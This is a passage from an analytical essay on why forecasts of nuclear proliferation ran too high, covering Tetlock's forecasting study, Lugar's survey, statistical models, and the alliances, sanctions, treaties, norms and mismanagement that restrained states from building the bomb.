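| 25 years | 12% | +4 | +6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| All | 8% | +1 | +3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Both groups overestimated proliferation overall, but the experts did so by less. The excess was largest at 25 years, where the experts' forecasts were too high by about a third and the non-experts' by about half. Kennedy's figures for new nuclear states were three to five times too high. The excess at 25 years depends on very few events. If one more country on both lists, such as Iran, had tested in time, the base rate would have been seven in 42, or 17 percent, and the experts' average would have been about right.

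When experts gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45 percent for non-experts (37 of 83). The experts' error rate is not bad, since forecasts of 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten. Experts also missed fewer of the changes that did happen, giving probabilities above 50 percent in 51 of 75 forecasts about them, compared with 46 of 160 for non-experts. These counts treat one person's answers for 5, 10 and 25 years as separate forecasts, so they contain less independent evidence than they seem to.

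Tetlock and colleagues had expected the experts to exaggerate, because specialists gain when their subject looks urgent, but they found the reverse on proliferation. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions, and those forecasts were too low, by 3 points against a 25-year base rate of 23 percent. Specialists in border conflicts did no better than the others. Because the same people underestimated border changes and secessions, a general tendency to make alarming predictions cannot fully explain the nuclear overestimates.

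### How much the study can support

There were only 15 experts across both years, they qualified as experts based on their own descriptions of their careers, and most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. The scale was also coarse. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a forecaster who saw a 3 percent chance had to answer 0 and one who saw a 7 percent chance had to answer 0.1. About 65 percent of all answers were zero. The average overestimates are smaller than one step on this scale, which is a reason not to read much into their exact size. In a study of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, Zeckhauser (2017) and his co-authors found that rounding probabilities to categories as coarse as everyday expressions of likelihood consistently made them less accurate, so a finer scale might have shown more skill.

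The choice of countries matters more, because adding Iceland and Fiji would have lowered the base rate and improved everyone's Brier score without any improvement in judgment. Tetlock and colleagues picked countries that had a weapons program, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. They concede that they chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance, in what they call "a placid period of history". They also report that the experts still lead when only the three countries that did test count as hard cases, and when Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya are added. This is their answer to the objection that the experts earned their lead by dismissing countries that any attentive newspaper reader would have dismissed.

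The wording of the question is another problem, because it was about declaring a nuclear arsenal rather than acquiring one. In two of the three cases, India and Pakistan, the forecasters were predicting whether a country that already had the means would publicly declare an arsenal. The scoring also treats South Africa, which gave up its secret arsenal after 1988, as no change. Of the three cases, only North Korea is a clear example of what Kennedy feared, a state getting the bomb for the first time.

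### Forecasts of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the experts said 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25, while the non-experts said 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. The correlation between expecting more proliferation and expecting more nuclear war was close to zero at every horizon. Someone's skill at predicting the spread of a weapon may therefore tell us little about their estimate of catastrophe.

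The 25 years without nuclear use barely help show which group was more accurate. That outcome had an 89 percent chance if the experts' 11 percent was correct, and an 82 percent chance if the non-experts' 18 percent was. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk could have been 5 percent a year. Even then, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use would have been better than one in four. These calculations also don't account for the fact that forecasts can be scored only if people survive to score them.

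They then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' Brier score became 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73, so the people with the best actual record would have had the worst one. The researchers note that, as a matter of logic, whenever experts think a disaster less likely than other people do, they look better until it happens and worse afterwards.

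How much worse depends on the scoring rule. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gave an event the probability *f* scores −ln(*f*) if it happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not, and lower is again better. If two people gave a war probabilities of 10 percent and 1 percent and the war comes, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, which are close because no Brier score can exceed 1. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecast of 0.1 percent would score 6.9, and a forecast of zero would score infinity. (To avoid this, the researchers counted answers of 0 as 0.01.) At these low probabilities, each further tenfold cut adds 2.3 to the logarithmic score but little to the Brier score.

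Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare disasters, where underestimates do the most harm, because it penalizes them more heavily. But the heavier penalty applies only once the disaster has happened. Until then, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent score 0.010 and 0.001, so a long quiet period does little to show which was right.

### Senator Lugar's survey

A larger group of experts did much worse a few years later. In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists and received 85 replies. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), he cautioned that it was not a scientific poll. The median respondent expected two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. For a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, the median estimate was 10 percent within five years and 20 percent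 within ten. The averages were higher, at 16.4 and 29.2 percent, because some respondents gave very high figures, including four who considered an attack within ten years certain.

At most one new nuclear state appeared, North Korea, and some respondents may have thought it already had a working bomb. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* leaves out North Korea and counts no new nuclear states by 2016. (It also reports the forecast as up to seven new states by then, but the median ten-year forecast was four.) Only five of the 83 people who answered the five-year question predicted no new nuclear states.

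The forecasts of attacks are harder to fault. There was no nuclear attack, but an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen. The survey also covered terrorist attacks with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for which the ten-year medians were 20, 15 and 40 percent. None of these attacks had occurred either, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras 2024). If the four risks were independent, the medians imply about a one in three chance that none of the attacks would happen in the decade. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent, so this rough figure suggests but doesn't prove that the respondents were too pessimistic. Booker and colleagues judge the predictions poor. Yet when they illustrated Bayesian updating by combining the survey answers with the absence of nuclear attacks, the average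 ten-year estimate fell only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

Some observers thought the choice of experts biased the survey toward high estimates. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in an appendix on how others used the survey, quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts naturally overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Michael Krepon, one of the 85 experts surveyed, discussed the failed forecasts in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He favored the political scientist Richard Betts's explanation that the people who take an interest in proliferation are those inclined to worry about it.

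Lugar's respondents do seem to have been worried about proliferation. He chose specialists whose opinions he valued, and of the 84 who answered, 66 thought their own government spent too little on preventing it and none thought it spent too much. But Bialik's explanation fits Tetlock's results badly, because the experts in Tetlock's study overestimated less than the generalists did.

How the question was asked may also have mattered. Tetlock's forecasters had to give a probability for each named country. The experts' 25-year probabilities add up to between three and four new declared nuclear states per list, compared with an actual average of two and a half. Lugar asked for a total, which respondents could give without deciding which countries it included.

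### What statistical models add

Statistical models, which might avoid experts' biases, have so far not predicted proliferation well. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered significant causes. He checked whether each variable still mattered when he changed the others in the model, and whether a model fitted to some of the cases could predict the rest. He also used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data to find complex patterns. Few of the variables did much to explain which states had sought the bomb, and even fewer improved prediction.

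Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely accept this, noting that there are more proposed explanations than cases and that the elaborate models predict little better than a very simple one. But a variable can predict poorly because researchers measured the wrong thing. Solingen and Malnight think that leaders who want to join the world economy tend to give up nuclear ambitions, and that the usual measure, a country's volume of trade, doesn't capture what leaders want. South Korea, for example, still traded very little when Park Chung-hee turned its policy outward in 1964.

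Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, had already found problems in the data and models. The dates on which nuclear programs began and ended are ambiguous, and researchers rarely checked whether other plausible dates would change their results. The models left out motives such as prestige and the power of bureaucracies. Researchers often chose datasets for convenience. Some of their findings were already common knowledge, and other findings left out facts that policymakers needed. Montgomery and Sagan use the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan to show the danger of relying on ready-made datasets, and they warn against hastily applying statistical results to policy.

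The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most researchers treat these causes as the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and states have built a system of treaties and inspections. He tests for such changes by fitting his models to a moving window of years.

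Tetlock's experts may have succeeded with a simpler method. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to four questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could make it stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb "but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were weakest.

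## Why most states that could build nuclear weapons did not

The forecaster who wrote in 1997 considered forces that deter states from building the bomb, which many writers around 1960 had left out. In a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, Denis Healey wrote that no state able to make atomic weapons had resisted doing so. He treated nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon without having built one, as a stage that states pass through on the way to a weapon. In Asterisk, Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries now keep some latency as a hedge.

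Forecasters naturally assumed that states able to build nuclear weapons would intend to. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study of how to control atomic energy, concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons need the same industry and technology. The United States then helped spread that technology through Atoms for Peace, which shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries. Forecasters could therefore use the list of countries receiving reactors to forecast which would build weapons.

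Nicholas Miller, the political scientist who also checked the early intelligence estimates, tested this reasoning in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point before 2010 and never pursued a weapon. (A state counts as pursuing a weapon if, for example, its cabinet decides to build one or its engineers develop technology that has no other use.) That total slightly overstates the evidence for his case, because seven of the states inherited their reactors at independence and four never put theirs into operation. Excluding them leaves 17. Seventeen other states pursued a weapon between 1954 and 2009. Only five of these had begun an energy program first, and only Argentina had a reactor running when it started pursuing a weapon.

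So ability alone was a poor guide to intention. Scholars have proposed several restraint mechanisms, meaning things that keep an actor from acquiring or using a dangerous capability within its reach. They disagree about which mattered most.

### Alliances and pressure from allies

A nuclear bomb adds less to a state's security when an ally has promised to protect that state. The ally can also discourage the state from building one by threatening to withdraw the promise. Robichaud describes the Cold War arrangement as a transaction in which states gave up their nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection by NATO or the Soviet Union. American allies have doubted since the early Cold War that the United States would defend them, and some considered building nuclear weapons for that reason. Miller (2024) writes in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that American governments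 generally managed these doubts with both coercion and reassurance.

South Korea fits this account well. It started a weapons program while it depended on American protection and stopped under American pressure. North Korea does not fit, because it wanted nuclear weapons even when it had the protection of China and the Soviet Union, which the Korean War had tested, and long before the Soviet collapse gave it reason to fear abandonment.

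In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that a great power's protection is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a state give up the bomb. Superpower commitments did not stop Pakistan, Iraq or Israel from pursuing nuclear weapons, while Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abandoned their nuclear weapons efforts without any such guarantee playing a part. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book *Nuclear Logics*, she notes that Japan made its most important nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its weakest and President Nixon and other officials were hinting that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb.

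These cases show that alliances are not a complete explanation, but they can matter a great deal without being necessary or sufficient for restraint. Solingen objects more persuasively that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the easiest cases for the alliance argument. Their alliances worked and their leaders had strong reasons of their own to cooperate, so success there is weak evidence of how well a security guarantee would restrain a less willing state.

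### Sanctions and force

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders who expect sanctions and would be badly hurt by them never start a nuclear weapons program, so nobody has to impose any. The leaders who go ahead have little to lose, and sanctions predictably fail to stop them. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of eating grass or leaves to get the bomb, and Pakistan got it. Counting only the cases in which a government imposed sanctions makes them look like a failure because it leaves out the programs they deterred.

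Miller argues that the US threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. He tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he reports that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb once the policy was in place, and that this largely explains the decline in proliferation over time. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

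Miller finds that a credible threat of sanctions can also halt a nuclear program already running, if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan, which the threat had not deterred from starting a program, is a good example. This mechanism cannot explain Sweden, which had given up the idea of a bomb before the American sanctions policy existed.

The effect of sanctions is also hard to isolate because the main exporters of nuclear technology began to restrict their sales in the same years, as the political scientist Julia Macdonald points out in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. States may have forgone nuclear weapons because they feared sanctions, because they could no longer buy the technology they needed, or both. A government also has little reason to comply if it expects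 sanctions to continue anyway, which is why Miller (2019) urged policymakers to make relief prompt and meaningful once a state has agreed to a bargain.

Military force has a more doubtful record. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that the Iraqi reactor was not a genuine proliferation threat and that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein's secret weapons project. He also argues that American military dominance after the Cold War does not explain the slow spread of the bomb, because the slowdown began in the 1970s.

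### The treaty, inspections and export controls

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that the NPT's inspections are supposed to restrain its members by giving governments better information about one another's programs and intentions and by making cheating riskier. No state has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its inspections.

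The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Robichaud compares the early version to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China and several states with active weapons programs stayed out, and members chose which facilities to declare to inspectors. Governments strengthened the system in response to failures. India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to agree on a list of items they would sell only under inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret program, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have accepted.

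Export controls also meant that a nuclear energy program could help keep a state from building a bomb, contrary to the early forecasters' reasoning. Such a program gives a state some of the means to build one, but it also makes the state easier to monitor and dependent on supplies that others can withhold. Foreign firms and inspectors visit, the reactors are easy to see, and most of them need fuel that few countries make. In 2017 Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on nuclear exports.

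In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each time it blocked at least part of the sale or obtained stricter safeguards. Brazil never built a bomb, which is consistent with export controls having worked, but Pakistan built one anyway. Iraq is the clearest failure of inspection. It had ratified the NPT, and neither inspectors nor Western intelligence agencies grasped the scale of its project until the 1991 Gulf War. A 1983 CIA report had found no identifiable weapons program there, partly because the analysts assumed that Iraq would need to buy a large reactor.

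The statistical evidence is divided on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

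The main difficulty in judging the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is that states choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted one, signed reluctantly under pressure, and then found that inspections hindered them. A third group signed under one government and regretted it under the next. Only the last two groups provide evidence that the treaty restrained states, but they are hard to identify because every government has a reason to claim it never wanted a bomb.

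Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, and compared members with non-members that looked very similar in their model. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, so non-members were nearly six times as likely to pursue them. Matching can only account for factors that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. It is therefore hard to believe that the treaty had no effect, but the true ratio could be well below six.

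### Cooperation between Washington and Moscow

Despite their Cold War rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together from the mid-1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe, one of Miller's reviewers in the 2019 roundtable, explains why with an argument he developed with Jane Vaynman. If the United States let its friends have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would do the same for its friends. Neither side would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over states that could now defend themselves. Each superpower therefore did better by denying nuclear weapons to everyone, as long as the other did the same.

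American officials reasoned this way. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help building a bomb, and the Gilpatric committee recognized that the United States could not stop proliferation without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union used its control of fuel supplies to restrain its clients' nuclear programs.

East Germany and Czechoslovakia fit this explanation. Both were among the 12 countries that the National Planning Association thought capable of making weapons in 1960, and both later built power reactors, but neither pursued a bomb. India doesn't fit, because it belonged to neither bloc and tested a device six years after the superpowers had agreed on the NPT. The explanation better accounts for why the rules applied to friends and enemies alike than for why particular states obeyed them.

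### Leaders who wanted trade

Solingen explains nuclear choices by how leaders stay in power. Some leaders promise growth through exports, foreign investment and access to foreign technology. A weapons program would put these at risk, so they have a strong reason to avoid one. Others rely on self-sufficiency, a large state and military sector, and nationalism. They have less foreign business to lose, and a bomb can serve them as a nationalist symbol. She uses this contrast to explain why, among states that considered the bomb from the late 1960s on, those in East Asia mostly made different choices from those in the Middle East, although both regions had many insecure governments.

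Solingen's theory works best for Taiwan, which faced a much larger enemy with nuclear weapons and doubted American protection. The analyst Joseph Yager had asked why Taiwan gave in so readily to American demands when other states resisted. Solingen answers that its ruling party, the Kuomintang, had staked its survival on exports and foreign investment. Her theory explains why South Korea's Park Chung-hee stopped his weapons program better than why he started it, since he had already turned his economic policy outward in 1964.

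Solingen's broader study, *Mapping Internationalization*, compared 98 governing coalitions in 19 states between 1948 and 1993 and found that those committed to opening their economies avoided weapons of mass destruction and started fewer international crises. But such a commitment is hard to measure. Solingen doesn't claim the theory covers the first five nuclear states, whose choices she attributes almost entirely to military rivalry. She also expects it to fail in some circumstances, for example if a global recession discredits the leaders who favor trade.

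Domestic opposition can restrain a government more directly. Sweden had no formal ally, and its military planners feared a Soviet attack. They first discussed a nuclear deterrent in 1948, and a serious campaign for one began in 1957. American Affairs attributes the end of that campaign partly to domestic opposition. Neither an alliance treaty nor a threat of sanctions can explain that outcome.

### Norms and a weapon with few uses

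Hymans argues that the effects of a nuclear explosion are so large, indiscriminate and lasting that the weapon is useless for almost every military purpose. A state that tries to build one therefore looks "paranoid and power-mad" to others, so the bomb appeals only to the few leaders who really are. Most other explanations of restraint assume that a bomb is valuable and that something made states forgo it.

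Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may be the most important restraint. He traces it to the horror that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to the treaties that formalized it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Such a treaty helps neighbors who would all rather go without the bomb but fear that one of them might build it.

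The best evidence for the norm is that it has survived repeated violations. Hymans lists India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, and North Korea's first three tests. In 2013 fewer states than ever were engaged in suspicious nuclear work, although observers had expected such shocks to lead one state after another to seek the bomb. The norm also held in Japan after North Korea's 2006 test, when criticism at home, including from within his own party, forced the conservative prime minister Shinzo Abe to clamp down on a debate about nuclear weapons. North Korea is the obvious exception, since it joined the NPT and then left it to build a bomb.

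The norm's strength is hard to judge because scholars infer it mainly from the restraint it is meant to explain. Japan also had an American guarantee, an export economy and legal limits on its nuclear program. Solingen concludes that these together made Japan's choice not to build the bomb virtually inevitable, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Not every government thinks the bomb is useless, and Miller describes a widespread fear that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has taught states the opposite, since Russia used nuclear threats to keep other countries from intervening, and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its soil.

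### Projects that failed

These explanations all concern the decision to build a bomb, but Hymans argues that forecasters also overestimated how many states could build one if they tried. He cites a United Nations panel's estimate that more than 40 states could do so within a few years, and former CIA director George Tenet's claim that a country could now become a nuclear power for $100 million.

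Hymans checked such claims against every project that had a clear commitment from the country's top leaders, 17 in all. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years on average. Iran's was still running, and the other six had failed. Later projects should have been quicker, because the secrets of the first bombs had leaked and equipment had come onto the black market.

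A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. If starting late made no difference, the chance that all seven unsuccessful projects (counting Iran's) would be among the later ten is about 0.6 percent (120 in 19,448). But the perfect early record depends on how Hymans defines a project. Sweden, for instance, studied the bomb and then dropped it, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. He says the pattern holds under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases.

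Hymans attributes the failures to management. Building a bomb takes years of difficult decisions, and projects go well when scientists and engineers can make them on technical grounds. The early nuclear states mostly had institutions that kept politicians from interfering. Most of the later projects were in developing countries under personal rule, where a leader could promote loyal people over competent ones and demand physically impossible results. The more such a leader wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere. Hymans rules out lack of money because the states that failed were on average richer when they started, with incomes of $5,520 per person compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded.

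Libya is his strongest example. In 1997 it bought a complete enrichment plant and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When it gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Yugoslavia's project failed in a different way. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb, but many of the scientists he had sent to Western laboratories for training stayed in the West, and some who returned worked against the project.

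North Korea's bomb is hard for Hymans to explain, since few states are more completely under one family's control, though he claimed only that such states would usually take longer and fail more often. China is harder still, because Mao Zedong's government was poor, chaotic and prone to interfere, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from politics. He may be right, but this explanation makes his theory difficult to refute, because any success under a bad government can be credited to an unusually good manager.

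Miller and Hymans also disagree about Iraq. Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its program. Hymans points out that after nearly ten years and about a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency judged in 1997 that an undisturbed program could have produced a bomb by 1994 at the earliest, an estimate Hymans considers too generous.

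### Treaty, coercion or mismanagement

Hymans gives the NPT only limited credit. He argues that weapons projects had already become slow and prone to fail in the 1970s and 1980s, even though inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that the treaty had a large effect, but they mostly address a different question. Hymans asks why states that defied the treaty had so much trouble building a bomb, while Fuhrmann and Lupu's main figures concern how many states tried. The treaty might have persuaded many governments not to seek a bomb even if it could not catch a government determined to cheat.

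The threat of American sanctions may also be connected to the mismanagement of nuclear programs. If it deterred states that traded with the United States and relied on its protection, it ruled out countries like South Korea and Taiwan, which had capable engineers and would have been among the likeliest to succeed. The remaining leaders ran isolated governments, the kind in which Hymans would expect a project to go badly. Sanctions could then have lowered the success rate without stopping any program already under way. Neither Miller nor Hymans makes this combined argument, but it would explain both the decline in new programs that Miller describes and the rise in failures that Hymans describes.

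Miller's and Solingen's explanations are harder to tell apart because they make nearly the same prediction. States that depend on the United States often have leaders who want foreign trade, and Miller himself describes the programs of recent decades as the work of "insulated, inward-looking regimes". Solingen stresses that American pressure failed in many places and asks what made some leaders receptive to it, while Miller stresses that these same leaders became much more cautious once the threat was credible. Pressure probably works only when leaders have something to lose and some reason to think that building a bomb would make them lose it.

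Solingen is more doubtful about the treaty. Few of her nine cases strongly support the idea that it was the main reason states gave up the bomb, and she suspects that states often decided to abstain before they decided to sign. Case studies can examine motives more closely than statistics can, but her nine countries had all considered a bomb, so they are not typical of the treaty's 191 members. The evidence suggests that the treaty did more to make restraint easier to maintain and safer for other states to rely on than to persuade determined governments to give up the bomb.

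### Which restraints had to be built

The argument from failed forecasts assumes that the forecasts were wrong because forecasters misjudged the danger, not because governments averted it. To test that assumption, it matters less which restraint was strongest than whether it would have existed if nobody had tried to stop proliferation. Most of the restraints would have existed in part anyway, but governments had to build the rest.

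| Restraint | Existed anyway | Had to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Guarantees that the superpowers gave for Cold War reasons | The condition that allies stay non-nuclear |
| Sanctions | Other countries' dependence on American trade and protection | US laws and regular use of sanctions from the late 1970s |
| Treaty and export controls | The difficulty of making bomb fuel | The NPT of 1968, exporters' rules from 1974, stricter inspections from the 1990s |
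| US-Soviet cooperation | A shared interest in keeping influence over allies | Joint negotiation and control of clients' programs |
| Economic strategy | Leaders' wish for growth through trade | Much of the economic penalty for building a bomb |
| Norms and limited use | The bomb's small military value and horror at its effects | Near-universal treaty membership and weapon-free zones |
| Mismanagement | Political interference and reluctant scientists | Very little |

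The entry for economic strategy is the easiest to get wrong, because the restraint in Solingen's theory depended largely on other governments' policies, even though leaders wanted trade for their own reasons. A bomb endangers trade mainly because other governments would respond by imposing sanctions or cancelling contracts. Without that response, an exporting country could have built a bomb and gone on exporting.

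The superpowers' common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons did not automatically lead them to act on it. In the 1950s the United States seriously considered letting certain allies have the bomb, and President Dwight Eisenhower thought its further spread was inevitable. Policymakers had to decide on a different policy, but this does not show whether the forecasts prompted that decision.

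Kennedy's figures were for 1970 and 1975. The American sanctions laws came after both dates, exporters had only just begun to coordinate, and the NPT still had many gaps. Alliances, superpower pressure, domestic politics and the bomb's own drawbacks were the main reasons the number of nuclear states stayed low in those years. Much of this already existed in 1963, and a forecaster could have allowed for it, as the CIA did that June. The later restraints are a better excuse for the CIA's December 1975 list of ten countries. Sanctions, export controls and stronger inspections all came into force during the period the list covered, so they may explain why Taiwan and South Korea never built the bombs that the analysts feared.

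Restraints that governments built can also decay. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell et al., 2023) credits American policy with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945, but argues that a worsening balance of power abroad and political polarization at home are eroding its foundations. Miller is less worried because the United States has handled many of the same problems before. He thinks it can still restrain Japan and South Korea, which rely on it for protection. He is more concerned about Iran, where American influence depends on the power to impose sanctions and a credible promise to lift them.

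## When a warning helps prevent what it predicts

Governments created some of the restraints that kept the number of nuclear states low, and the officials involved had heard alarming forecasts. If those forecasts led them to act, part of the gap between forecast and outcome would be a result of the warnings and should not be counted as forecasting error.

### Conditional and self-defeating forecasts

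A conditional forecast says what will happen if governments adopt, or fail to adopt, a stated policy. Kennedy's figures for the 1970s applied only if the negotiations failed. Nobody can score such a forecast directly unless its condition holds. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst within five years unless the owner repairs it, and the owner repairs it, the dam's survival doesn't show whether the engineer was right.

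A self-defeating forecast causes actions that make the predicted event less likely. In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action, the sociologist Robert K. Merton observed that a public prediction can change the course of the events it describes. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and the masses more miserable. Socialists spread that message, workers organized to bargain collectively, and their bargaining slowed the process Marx had predicted. Merton later wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a false belief and so make it true. For example, a rumor that a sound bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation could have either effect. They might lead the great powers to restrict the bomb, or lead a nervous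 government to get one before its neighbors did.

A conditional forecast can be right without influencing anybody. If exporters had restricted nuclear sales for purely commercial reasons, a forecast of what would have happened without the restrictions might still have been correct. So a forecaster accused of exaggeration needs to show only that policy prevented the outcome, while someone who claims that the warning did good also has to show that it led to the policy.

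### An example with ten states

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each of ten states has a 50 percent chance of going nuclear without intervention, so a forecaster warns of five new nuclear states. Other governments respond in 80 percent of cases, and a response cuts a state's chance to 12.5 percent. On average, two states meet no response, and one of them builds the bomb (2 × 0.5). The other eight meet a response, and on average one of them builds it (8 × 0.125). The expected total is two new nuclear states instead of the five forecast.

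The forecast of five states was exactly right about what would happen without a response. A critic who compares it with the actual total of two will conclude that it was 2.5 times too high, and may divide the next warning by 2.5. Five would be a mistake only as a plain prediction, which has to allow for what governments will do. Someone who knew all the numbers would have forecast five states if nobody acted and two in practice. In principle, Kennedy's warning of March 1963 and the CIA's calm estimate that June could both have been right in this way.

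If a forecaster gives each of ten states a 50 percent chance of building the bomb, other governments respond, and only two states build it, the total alone cannot show whether the responses worked. Two is also the expected number if each state's chance was always 20 percent and the responses achieved nothing. States that met no response provide better evidence, because about half of them should build the bomb if the forecaster was right, and about a fifth if the lower figure was. Even this comparison can mislead, because governments do not choose their targets at random. If they concentrate on states that are easy to persuade, their policy will look more effective than it is.

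The example can also separate the policy's effect from the warning's. If governments would have responded in half of the cases without a forecast, the expected number of new nuclear states would have been 10 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125), or about 3.1. The policy prevented three nuclear states, but the warning accounts for only about one of them.

### Four tests for crediting a warning

Since the outcome cannot settle the matter, a claim that a warning worked needs other evidence. Four tests seem reasonable:

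- Receipt: the people who made the decision received the warning.
- Action: they then did something they were not already doing.
- Reasoning: they cited the warning, or the reasoning behind it, when they acted.
- Live option: the state concerned might really have built the bomb, and the action closed that possibility.

The receipt, action and reasoning tests provide evidence that the warning produced the response, but a warning can pass all three and still have been false. Only the live-option test addresses whether the response changed the outcome. It is the hardest to apply because it requires a judgment about what a government would otherwise have done.

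### The test ban of 1963

McNamara titled his February 1963 memorandum "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", so he meant it as a conditional forecast. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, date it to 16 February, four days later than Lavoy does. According to their summary, McNamara doubted that every country able to build the bomb would do so within ten years, given the cost and likely international pressure. He thought a comprehensive test ban was necessary to deter new nuclear states but not sufficient.

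The memorandum easily passes the tests of receipt and reasoning. It went to Kennedy, who wanted a test ban partly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That summer McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would slow the spread by leaving new nuclear states able to test only underground, which was slower and more expensive. He called this one of the treaty's great advantages.

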